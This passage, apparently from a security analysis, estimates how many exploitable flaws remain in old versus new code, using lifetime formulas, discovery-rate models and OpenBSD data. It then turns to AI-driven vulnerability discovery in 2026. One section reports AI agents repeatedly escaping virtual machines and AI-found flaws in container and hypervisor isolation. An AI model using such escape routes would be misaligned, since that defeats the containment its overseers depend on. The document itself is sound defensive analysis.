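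Changing the mean lifetime doesn't reverse this result. With Chromium's mean, the old code would have 9 flaws left, and with Tcpdump's it would have 56. At the study's mean, the old code would have to be more than 14 years old to have only 3 flaws left, and that age is slightly beyond the range where the curve fits.

If new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line as a five-year-old component, the component has fewer reachable flaws only when its reachable code is less than 3.4 times as large as the new program. For a new program of 3,000 lines, that limit is about 10,000 lines. If a system-call filter reduced the old component's reachable code from 100,000 lines to 8,000, that code would contain between 2 and 3 flaws, slightly fewer than the new program. Measuring how much of a component an attacker can reach may therefore improve the estimate more than refining the mean lifetime.

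The comparison assumes that the laboratory will run only one of the two programs. If it puts a new proxy in front of an old hypervisor, the combined system has the flaws of both. If the new proxy uses a standard networking library, the proxy's estimate should include flaws in the reachable part of that library.

A count also treats all flaws as equally bad. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) likewise notes that a bug's age does not reveal how severe it is or whether an attacker can reach or exploit it. A two-week-old bug that anyone on the internet can trigger may be a disaster, while an old one in code that never runs is harmless. The function of the flawed component matters too, so one flaw in a proxy that holds credentials could be worse than several in a program that only writes logs. The count also leaves out specification errors.

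### Reading the age of each line

In the formula, t is the age of the code, but people tend to substitute the age of the project, which can be very different. In *curl source code age* (2024), Stenberg found that more than half of curl's code had been written since 2020, although the project dates from the 1990s. About a quarter was from before 2014, almost 10% from before 2008, and only 0.64% of the lines from before 2000.

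Anyone with a copy of a project's git repository can make the same measurement. For one file in one release, the command looks like this:

```
git blame -w --line-porcelain v2.4 -- proxy.c | grep '^author-time '
```

The command prints one date for each line of the file, in seconds since the start of 1970. The -w option ignores changes that only affect spacing. Stenberg's script runs git blame on every source file in every release and counts the lines from each period. The developer Kees Cook has adapted it for Linux. A laboratory needs to check only the release it plans to run and, ideally, only the files that a sandboxed program can reach.

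The table below applies the formula separately to each age group in an imaginary component of 100,000 lines, with roughly the mix of ages that curl's code had in late 2024. As before, the assumptions are one flaw per thousand new lines and the study's mean lifetime.

| Lines written | Number of lines | Typical age (years) | Flaws at the start | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2020 | 50,000 | 2.4 | 50 | 28 |
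| 2014 to 2019 | 25,000 | 7.8 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008 to 2013 | 15,000 | 13.8 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Before 2008 | 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 |

The total is about 32 flaws, nearly all of them in the newest half of the code. Treating the whole component as 25 years old would give an estimate of less than one. Using the average age of the lines, about seven years, would give 17, which is still too low because the young lines contribute so much. The total would be higher for curl itself, since its vulnerabilities last longer. Stenberg put their average age at about eight years in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), and with that mean the same table would total about 50.

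A project that keeps adding code may therefore never get close to zero flaws. If developers add 10,000 lines a year with one flaw per thousand, they introduce ten flaws a year. Each lasts 4.1 years on average, so the code will hold about 41 flaws at any time, whether the project is ten years old or forty. A component that has nearly stopped changing, and whose maintainers still fix the flaws outsiders find, is a better candidate for reuse than an equally old one that gains features every month.

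Some projects maintain older releases that receive fixes but few new features, though the fixes have to reach those releases. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities across six long-term releases. The median time from introduction to fix was 1,976 days overall, ranging from 1,112 days in the newest release to 2,677 in the oldest. They conclude that newer releases tend to get fixes sooner. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since most flaws in an old release must be at least as old as the release, so the figures don't prove that maintainers neglect it. A laboratory would do better to check how long recent fixes took to reach the release it wants to run.

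Git's dates can be misleading too. Linux moved to git in April 2005 without its earlier history, so every line older than that appears to date from the day of the move. Przymus and colleagues also found that maintainers often combine several small changes into one large commit, which hides when each part was written. Renaming a variable makes an old line look new. A flaw can also arise when someone changes how new code calls an old function, so the vulnerable lines may be much older than the vulnerability.

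### Flaws that are missing from the record

All these lifetimes come from flaws that somebody found and fixed. Flaws that are still hidden have no end date, and leaving them out makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. The effect can be strong. In Qu's data, kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 lasted only 0.8 years, but no bug from 2022 could have lasted five years by the count in January 2026.

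Qu sees real progress in a different comparison, the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Some of that improvement is probably an illusion too, because Qu could count only bugs whose fixes carried a tag naming the commit at fault, and developers rarely used the tag in the early years. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within months would usually be missing from the data.

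Hidden flaws also reduce the advantage of old code. Suppose that for every 100 flaws that follow the exponential curve, another 50 stay hidden throughout. New code then contains 150 flaws. After five years, about 30 of the first group and all 50 of the second remain, about 80 in total. The ratio of flaws in new code to flaws in old code drops from 3.4 to 1.9. Nobody knows the true number of hidden flaws, so 3.4 is better treated as an optimistic estimate for the study's projects than as a midpoint.

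Very old bugs are more common in Qu's data than an exponential curve would predict. With a mean lifetime of 2.1 years, the curve implies that 9% of bugs should last more than five years and under 1% more than ten. Qu found 13.5% and 4.2%. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the rate of fixes to kernel code, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the code's age. But most of the bugs in both datasets are not known vulnerabilities, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the exponential curve fitted vulnerabilities better than the alternatives they tried. The formula still seems usable for code that is about five years old, but its prediction that 20-year-old code is almost free of flaws shouldn't be trusted.

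Public records also omit flaws that attackers find and keep secret. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that government contractors, brokers and private research groups have searched mature software for more than two decades, so an old flaw that has just become public may already have been known. A flaw's measured lifetime ends when the fix enters the project's repository, but a laboratory remains exposed until it installs that fix.

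In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggested a way to check whether a project is running out of old flaws. If tools had found nearly all of them, only recent vulnerabilities would be left to discover, and the age of vulnerabilities at discovery would drop towards zero. In April 2026, he saw no sign of this in curl. Beale found the opposite trend in the Linux kernel, where the median age of newly fixed vulnerabilities rose from just over three years in 2022–25 to 4.9 years in 2026, and a quarter of them were more than ten years old.

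From 2019 to 2025, the rate of fixes for kernel code of any given age was nearly constant. As AI tools came into wide use in 2026, the rate roughly tripled for code more than six months old, and it rose most for the oldest code. This revives the objection, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had doubted, that old code seemed clean partly because few people were searching it. It also means that a mean lifetime calculated before 2026 reflects how hard people were looking for flaws as well as how many there were.

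## Reading the rate at which flaws are found

A second way to estimate how many flaws a component still has is to look at how often flaws have been reported. If a fixed body of code has a limited number of flaws and developers repair each one reported, reports should become rarer as fewer flaws remain. A laboratory can check whether this happened from the dates of past reports.

A falling rate can mean that few flaws are left, that the remaining ones are harder to find, or that people have lost interest in looking. The discovery dates alone don't show which.

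Developers add flaws along with new features, so reports about a whole project can arrive at a steady rate for decades while its oldest code becomes safer. To find out whether old code improves, researchers therefore count only flaws in code that existed on a certain date.

### Two discovery-rate models and a trend test

A discovery-rate model is a formula for how many vulnerabilities people will find per unit of time or effort. Engineers first developed these models for ordinary bugs, to help decide when they had tested a program enough.

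In the exponential model, every flaw is equally easy to find. If a program starts with N flaws and a searcher has a chance b of finding any particular one on a given day, the expected number of reports per day after t days is

rate(t) = N · b · e^(−bt)

The rate at which flaws are found is assumed to be proportional to the number left, so each repair lowers it by the same amount. The total found approaches N, the number of flaws at the start, so fitting the curve to past reports also estimates how many remain. The same assumption produces exponentially distributed lifetimes.

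Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, applied this model to a test in which a program had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. The failure rate had dropped from about 13 an hour to 0.85, and the fitted curve predicted 105 failures in total. The model estimated that the testers would most likely reach their target rate after five more failures and about five more hours.

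Their article also describes Musa's logarithmic model, which suits programs where some flaws are much easier to trigger than others. The easy ones tend to turn up first, so early repairs lower the rate more than later ones do. Each repair cuts the rate by roughly the same percentage, which depends on a constant θ:

rate(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

found(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

Here λ₀ is the rate at the start, and found(t) is the expected number of flaws found by day t. A logarithm grows without limit, so this model has no final total, and reports keep coming at a falling rate.

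The Laplace test looks for a trend without relying on either formula. If reports arrived at random at a constant average rate, their dates would be spread evenly over the period and the average date would be close to the middle. The test measures how far the average date is from the middle, compared with the distance that chance would usually produce. A result below −1.96 is significant evidence of a falling rate at the 95% level, and a result above 1.96 is significant evidence of a rising rate. A result between the two is inconclusive rather than evidence of a constant rate, and the test can easily miss a real decline when there are few reports.

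### Rescorla's four operating systems

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities makes software measurably safer. He took the records of four operating systems from ICAT, a US government vulnerability index: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39).

Rescorla fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the number of reports per quarter and found no significant trend in any of the four systems. The exponential fit failed on the Windows data because they were so irregular. The Laplace test showed a decline only at the very end of each record, where he thought the data were too incomplete to rely on. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, later treated Red Hat as an exception, so his result is sometimes reported as holding for three of the four systems.

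Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Even when he combined the data on many programs in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline, the number of remaining flaws took about two and a half years to halve. Severe flaws did not run out any faster than the rest.

These results are weak evidence that the rate was constant. Three of the four straight lines sloped downwards, and with so few reports per quarter, a moderate decline could easily fail to reach significance. ICAT also recorded the versions people had reported as vulnerable, which often don't show when the flaw entered the code.

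Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, avoided the second problem by reading old source code to date each flaw. He followed version 2.2 of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, for 54 months. The logarithmic model fitted best, but the Laplace test still did not rule out a constant rate. Three of his seven models fitted acceptably when he counted groups of related flaws as single discoveries, which gave 68 data points, but none did when he counted the flaws separately, which gave 79.

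### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter then collected a longer record of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. They found 140, of which 87, or 62%, were already in the code at the start of that period. Old code also made up 61% of the lines in the final version, so its share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the code.

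Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. When Ozment and Schechter divided the same period into eighths, the counts were too small to show a pattern, which may help explain why Rescorla saw none in his quarterly counts. The Laplace test showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year.

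Most of the change came from fewer bursts of reports. In the first half, 39 reports came within 25 days of the previous one, compared with 13 in the second half. The number of longer gaps went from 17 to 18. The easy flaws may have run out, or the bursts may have come from a few people who worked through one part of the system and then moved on.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests. It estimated that the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. The decline was slower than the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured across 11 projects, which would have brought the rate down to 16% of its starting value instead of 47%. OpenBSD's developers had audited the code extensively before the study began, so many of the easy-to-find flaws were probably already gone.

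Ozment and Schechter also calculated how many flaws people had reported in the code that each release added or changed.

| OpenBSD release | New or changed lines (millions) | Flaws reported by November 2005 | Flaws per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (all existing code) | 10.14 | 87 | 8.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 14 | 33.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 6 | 21.8 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 7 | 9.1 |
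| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 5.38 | 8 | 1.5 |

The figure for the last seven releases is low partly because searchers had less than four years to examine any of them. Renamed files also inflated the line counts for some releases, including 2.6 and 2.9.

Release 2.4 had the highest density. It introduced OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys, which together accounted for five of its 14 flaws. Ozment and Schechter thought security code might be more likely to contain vulnerabilities, or might attract more people looking for them. Either explanation matters to a laboratory, because a custom safeguard is new security code. But if attention explains the density, the safeguard could have just as many flaws as the code in release 2.4, with far fewer of them reported.

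These densities are all far below the one flaw per thousand lines that Android's history suggests for new C and C++ code. Even release 2.4 had only a thirtieth of that density. Part of the gap could be due to OpenBSD's careful development, or to fewer people looking for flaws in its code.

### The 67.6% estimate and a forecast

Ozment and Schechter also reported that, according to the logarithmic model, people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by the end of the study. That figure implies that the code began with 129 flaws, of which 87 had been found and 42 were left. But the logarithmic model has no final total, so it can't be used to calculate the share found.

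The 67.6% is a "purification level", which Ozment describes as a normalised estimate of how free of vulnerabilities a program is, where 1 means none are left. He notes that the formula he used is undefined for models with an infinite number of failures. The figure is better read as a score, perhaps useful for comparing similar programs, than as a way to count the remaining flaws.

The two daily rates are more useful, because they can produce a forecast. The study lasted 2,738 days, so the logarithmic formula gives

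θ = (0.051/0.024 − 1) / (0.051 × 2,738) ≈ 0.00806

Each discovery therefore lowered the rate by about 0.8%. For the next 7.5 years, the expected number of reports is

found(5,476) − found(2,738) = (1/0.00806) · ln(3.25/2.125) ≈ 53

The same formula gives 94 reports for the study period, when there were 87, so its forecasts may be slightly high. The table below extends the forecast and compares it with an exponential curve through the same two rates, although Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit their data.

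| Time after November 2005 | Further reports, logarithmic model | Further reports, exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 8 |
| 7.5 years | 53 | 46 |
| 15 years | 90 | 68 |
| 30 years | 141 | 83 |
| Eventually | No limit | 87 |

The choice of model matters a great deal for judging whether the old code is nearly free of flaws, though it makes no difference to planning next year's repairs. Under the logarithmic model, searchers would find the 42 supposedly remaining flaws in less than six years and then keep finding more.

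Ozment himself later lost confidence in fitting such curves. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, he argued that most work on them was theoretically unsound, particularly in assuming that each discovery is independent of the others. In practice, someone who finds one flaw often looks for similar ones nearby. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007), he found that some types of discovery in OpenBSD were dependent in this way, and he did not fit a model to the data. He still found evidence that the discovery rate was falling. The decline in OpenBSD is therefore better supported than any forecast based on it.

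### Longer records and whole programs

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. It collected 263 vulnerabilities, including 114 found in the 14 and a half years after the earlier study ended. The logarithmic model predicts about 88 reports over that period in the pre-1998 code alone. That would be 77% of the 114, compared with 62% from code that old in the first study, so the forecast was probably too high. This is only a rough check because the two studies counted flaws slightly differently.

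Shi and colleagues found that vulnerability density fell from release to release, both in OpenBSD and in nine years of Firefox. Part of this fall occurred because searchers had less time to examine the latest releases. The density in newly written code went up and down without improving. A project's long record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of code its developers added last month, even if they also made the old code safer.

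The comparison between the two programs is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues estimated how many of the flaws discovered later were already present in each program at a given time. The average was 45.9 per million lines for Firefox and 3.9 for OpenBSD, but the median flaw lasted 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD. Firefox may have been more flawed, but more people searching would also find more flaws, and find them sooner. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Firefox's popularity may have biased the comparison. A laboratory that chose the component with fewer reported flaws could end up with the one that fewer people had examined.

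Counts for whole programs, which combine old and new code, give less sign of improvement. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether vulnerabilities become scarcer and more expensive to fix as developers work through them. They counted the code changes that fixed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software, the Apache web server and Tomcat, which runs web applications written in Java. Mozilla's rate fell by 93% from its peak in 2007, but its developers were moving to a different code repository at the time, and activity of every kind fell in the old one. Apache's rate was roughly constant from 2007, and Tomcat's rose. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that easily fixed vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out. Subramani (2014), in *Security Profile of Fedora*, also found a roughly constant rate of security problems in Fedora, a version of Linux.

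These results don't contradict the decline in OpenBSD, which concerned only code written before 1998. They matter more to a laboratory that installs every update, because it runs the new code along with the old. The OpenBSD result is a better guide for a component that has almost stopped changing.

### The quiet period after release

Both formulas put the highest rate on the first day, when the most flaws are present. In real programs, discovery often starts more slowly. For example, Clark and colleagues described a honeymoon effect, in which new releases tend to go a while before anyone publishes a first vulnerability. Across the 700 releases they studied, the median wait for the first vulnerability was 1.54 times as long as the wait from the first to the second. For major releases, which usually contain more new code, it was 1.8 times as long.

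Rescorla also thought that reports became somewhat more frequent at first, perhaps because more people were using the software. Ozment saw an early rise in reports for OpenBSD 2.2 and suggested the same cause. A curve that rises before it falls would fit this pattern better, but none of the models that passed his tests had that shape. Until the rate has peaked, a small number of reports is almost no evidence of how many flaws the software has.

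Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon, the quiet period before the first vulnerability is found, mainly to unfamiliarity with the code. They compared its length with the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new to the release as when it came from an earlier version. The first discovery might also shorten the wait for the second by producing tools or ideas that help find it, or by drawing attention to the program as an easy target.

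The median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed-source ones, even though anyone could read the open-source code. Learning how a system works seems to take time whether or not its code is public, so keeping a custom tool's source secret may not extend its honeymoon much.

Some reused code had no quiet period. About 21% of the inherited vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out, so an attacker could try a known method on the first day. A laboratory that copies a mature component into its own product takes on this risk if it falls behind on updates. Attackers would know the program well, and it would lack the repairs that are the main reason for reusing it.

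Attackers' head start with familiar code is therefore mainly a short-term disadvantage of reuse. Over a longer period, the well-known component gains the advantage if developers fix the flaws that attackers find, because a custom component keeps its flaws. We can't tell from the honeymoon data when this happens, because Clark and colleagues timed only the first four vulnerabilities in each release and did not estimate how many were left.

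A custom tool with no reported vulnerabilities may still be in its honeymoon, or may never have had an attacker. Suppose a laboratory's new proxy has three flaws. If outsiders searched it as hard as they search the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, where the average flaw lasted 1,501 days, the chance of a year without any reports would be

e^(−3 × 365/1,501) ≈ 48%

With a tenth as much searching, the chance of finding no flaws in a year would be 93%. The chance of finding none in five years would be 69%, compared with only 3% under the full amount of searching. Finding no flaws is therefore good evidence in a program's favor when many people are trying to break it, but poor evidence when hardly anyone outside the laboratory has seen it.

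### Effort and findability

The rate of reports is the product of two quantities:

reports per day = hours of searching per day × flaws found per hour

A laboratory wants to know the second quantity, which we can call findability. Findability falls when there are fewer flaws or when the remaining ones are harder to find. Reports show only the product of the two quantities.

What the fall from 58 to 28 reports in OpenBSD means therefore depends on how much people searched for flaws. If they searched as much in the second half of the study as in the first, flaws became about half as easy to find. If they searched twice as much, flaws became about a quarter as easy to find. If they searched half as much, the code became no harder to break, and reports fell only because people searched less.

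Ozment thought the number of searchers had probably grown, since interest in computer security grew rapidly between 1997 and 2002. If so, OpenBSD improved more than the reports suggest. But growth in the field doesn't show how many of the newcomers looked at OpenBSD, which did not publish figures on its use. Ozment suggested using the number of people who posted to security mailing lists as a rough substitute. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain.

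Neuhaus and Plattner counted the people who fixed vulnerabilities. This number correlated with the number of fixes at 0.77 for Mozilla and 0.92 for Tomcat, but only 0.22 for Apache. However, the people who fix flaws are often not the ones who find them, and a project with more reports may assign more people to fix them.

Ordinary software testing has this problem much less. Musa and Ackerman measured time in hours of processor use because a program that nobody runs never fails. They also required testers to choose inputs in the proportions that real users would. Attackers look for inputs that real users would almost never enter, and a skilled attacker can learn more in an hour than a beginner in a month. Hours of searching are therefore a poor measure of effort even when recorded, and AI tools can now change both the number of hours and how much searchers find in each one.

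Prices offer one way around the missing records. Ozment proposed offering a steadily rising reward for a new vulnerability in a product. If nobody claims the reward even when it is large, the flaws are probably hard to find, because the money gives people a reason to search. The reward wouldn't reveal how many flaws there are, and at the time many companies were reluctant to pay for vulnerabilities.

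Another approach is to record the effort spent on testing directly. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues propose a model that accounts for testers' different activities, which earlier models left out. A laboratory can log the activities of the people it hires to attack its own tools, but nobody has such a log for the outsiders who have spent decades searching Linux for flaws.

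## Discounting past attacks when attackers improve

A component that has survived twenty years of attacks has been tested only against the methods attackers had in those years. In 2026, AI models became able to find flaws in code that experts had searched for decades, for about $20 per attempt. A laboratory that reuses a component because of its long record has to decide how much to discount that record.

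### The search with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent about a month using it to look for unreported vulnerabilities, as they describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They avoided known ones because the model might have memorised them from its training data.

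The researchers put each program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, starting with the highest-rated, and could read the code, run the program and test their guesses. A final copy checked each report and dropped the trivial ones. People almost never intervened after the first request.

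On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 40 to 60, each finding cost at most $330 to $500. The flaw entered the code at about the time Ozment and Schechter's record of OpenBSD begins, so searchers missed it throughout the decline in reports that the two observed.

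Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000 in total, revealed a 16-year-old flaw and several others. The 16-year-old flaw began as a mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability after a change in 2010. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical because they thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

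The researchers concentrated on memory-safety flaws, partly because software tools can confirm them automatically. Their results are therefore evidence about coding defects, mostly in C and C++, and offer little evidence about specification errors. Anthropic also chose which examples to publish, and it withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public couldn't tell how often the model had flagged sound code. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model raised false alarms.

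### From candidates to repairs

Later totals resolve part of the objection. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme, and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Anthropic's November update of that dashboard (2026).

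| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

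That rate doesn't apply to reports that skip the firms' review. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 such findings for curl and analysed 34. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Maintainers also rate the real flaws as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. But even if half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws turned out not to matter, that would still leave about 3,000 that earlier searchers had missed in established software.

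Repairs have not kept up with reports. Between the two dates in the table, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. Some reports were recent or mistaken, and Anthropic can miss a fix that a project releases without an announcement. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* had predicted in May that cheap discovery would move the bottleneck to validating, patching and shipping.

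The number of repairs is disputed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism, rejects the rest, and notes that neither total includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

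### Flaws in isolation software

Anthropic's engineers had praised certain components for surviving so much attention, including container runtimes, the programs that start containers and keep them apart. Docker and Kubernetes both use a runtime called runc by default. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three high-severity flaws that affected container isolation, according to the CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes. The CNCF credits four researchers with the discoveries and says developers of two rival runtimes were working on similar flaws.

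In July 2026, Nebula Security announced a Linux kernel flaw that its AI system had found. This flaw too affected container isolation, and patches were already available (Whittaker, 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). Anthropic's April study reported one flaw in an unnamed hypervisor, though the model could not build a working attack from it. By November, Anthropic had published vulnerability records that included one flaw in Firecracker, one more in runc and two in the Linux kernel. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents repeatedly escaped standard virtual machines, and calls for isolation software with a small attack surface and rapid patching.

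These cases don't show that a laboratory could write a better isolation boundary, since nobody has run the same searches on home-made hypervisors.

### Two readings of the old flaws

On a pessimistic reading, old code contained flaws that earlier attackers could not find, so its record overstated its safety. The FFmpeg flaw fits this reading, and the Firefox results fit it better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The two versions presumably shared most of their code, so the first AI search had missed most of what the second one found. Models have also improved quickly on standard tests. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, the share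 of vulnerabilities that models could find rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

On an optimistic reading, the same searches are now finding the remaining undiscovered flaws, starting with those in popular code. Anthropic's free scanning service accepts established open-source projects that many people depend on, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that brand-new projects typically don't qualify. A laboratory's private proxy is neither open-source nor widely used, so nobody will search it for flaws unless the laboratory does so or pays someone else to. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, models do best on code like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on specialised systems. An attacker who knows a specialised system well can make up for the model's weakness by guiding it.

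Both readings can be true, because one concerns the past and the other the future. People can reasonably dispute how much of the reserve is left and whether the next model will uncover more of it.

If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, they can probably find few others. Between 8 September and 2 November, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of the increase may reflect late recording. Similar models also tend to miss the same flaws, so the overlap is less reassuring than it looks.

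A laboratory can roughly discount an old record by dividing its length by how much faster searchers have become. If they now cover in one year what used to take them ten, twenty quiet years before 2026 are worth about two years of quiet today. This applies only to flaws that the older methods could have found, and the twenty years are no evidence about any others. A component's record is therefore most informative for the period after capable models began to search it, though a clean result from one model is weak evidence about what a much better one would find.

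### A model of search and repair

When attackers and defenders both search for flaws faster, defenders remove flaws sooner. This lowers a laboratory's exposure, but exposure also rises because more flaws become known before the laboratory has installed the repairs. A simple model shows when each effect is larger.

Suppose a component has 30 undiscovered flaws, close to the earlier estimate for 100,000 lines of five-year-old code. Defenders take 1,500 days on average to find any given flaw, about the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. We guess that attackers search a tenth as hard, so they take 15,000 days on average.

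When defenders find a flaw, the model assumes that attackers learn of it at once, and the laboratory stays exposed for L days until it has installed the repair. When attackers find a flaw first, they keep it secret, and the exposure lasts until defenders find the flaw too and the repair arrives. Let N be the number of flaws at the start, and let b and a be the daily rates at which defenders and attackers find any particular one. After t days, where t is at least L, the expected numbers are

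known only to attackers = N · e^(−bt) · (1 − e^(−at))

found by defenders, repair not installed = N · (e^(−b(t−L)) − e^(−bt))

The first line multiplies the number of flaws defenders have missed so far by the share of those flaws that attackers have found. The second counts the flaws defenders found in the last L days. Exposure is the sum of the two.

The table uses a repair lag of six weeks, except in the row with faster repairs. The tenfold increase in search matches the increase in bug-finding rates that several Glasswing partners reported to Anthropic. The last row is for a custom program with 3 flaws, assuming that attackers search it as hard as they search the large component and that defenders don't search it at all.

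| Scenario | Exposed flaws after 6 weeks | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search stays at the old level | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Both sides search ten times as hard | 8.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Both search ten times as hard, and repairs take four days | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Only attackers search ten times as hard | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Custom program, only attackers search, ten times as hard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

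If both sides speed up and repairs still take six weeks, exposure jumps to about nine times its old level. It stays above the old level for a little over a year and then falls far below it. Cutting repair time to four days removes most of the jump. If only attackers speed up, exposure keeps growing for at least two years, because defenders aren't finding the flaws that attackers already know.

The custom program is safer than the large component for about the first 15 months because it starts with a tenth of the flaws. After that it is less safe, and the gap widens as defenders remove flaws from the large component. If the custom program's owner paid for an equally thorough search and repaired flaws equally fast, it would have a tenth of the large component's exposure throughout.

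*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a fourfold speed-up from AI and also finds that the balance between attackers and defenders matters most. When both sides used AI, the long-run number of open vulnerabilities didn't change, because vulnerabilities also appeared four times as fast. When only attackers used it, the number grew substantially.

Defenders may have had a short head start in practice. AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. In the model, if only defenders could search ten times as much for a few months, they would remove many flaws before attackers caught up, provided the laboratory installed the repairs.

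A system can also be exposed to a flaw without being attacked through it. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, likewise find that attackers concentrate on a small subset of known flaws. These averages are less reassuring for a laboratory with determined enemies, because an attack on a single target may never be publicly recorded.

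### What changes when developers keep adding code

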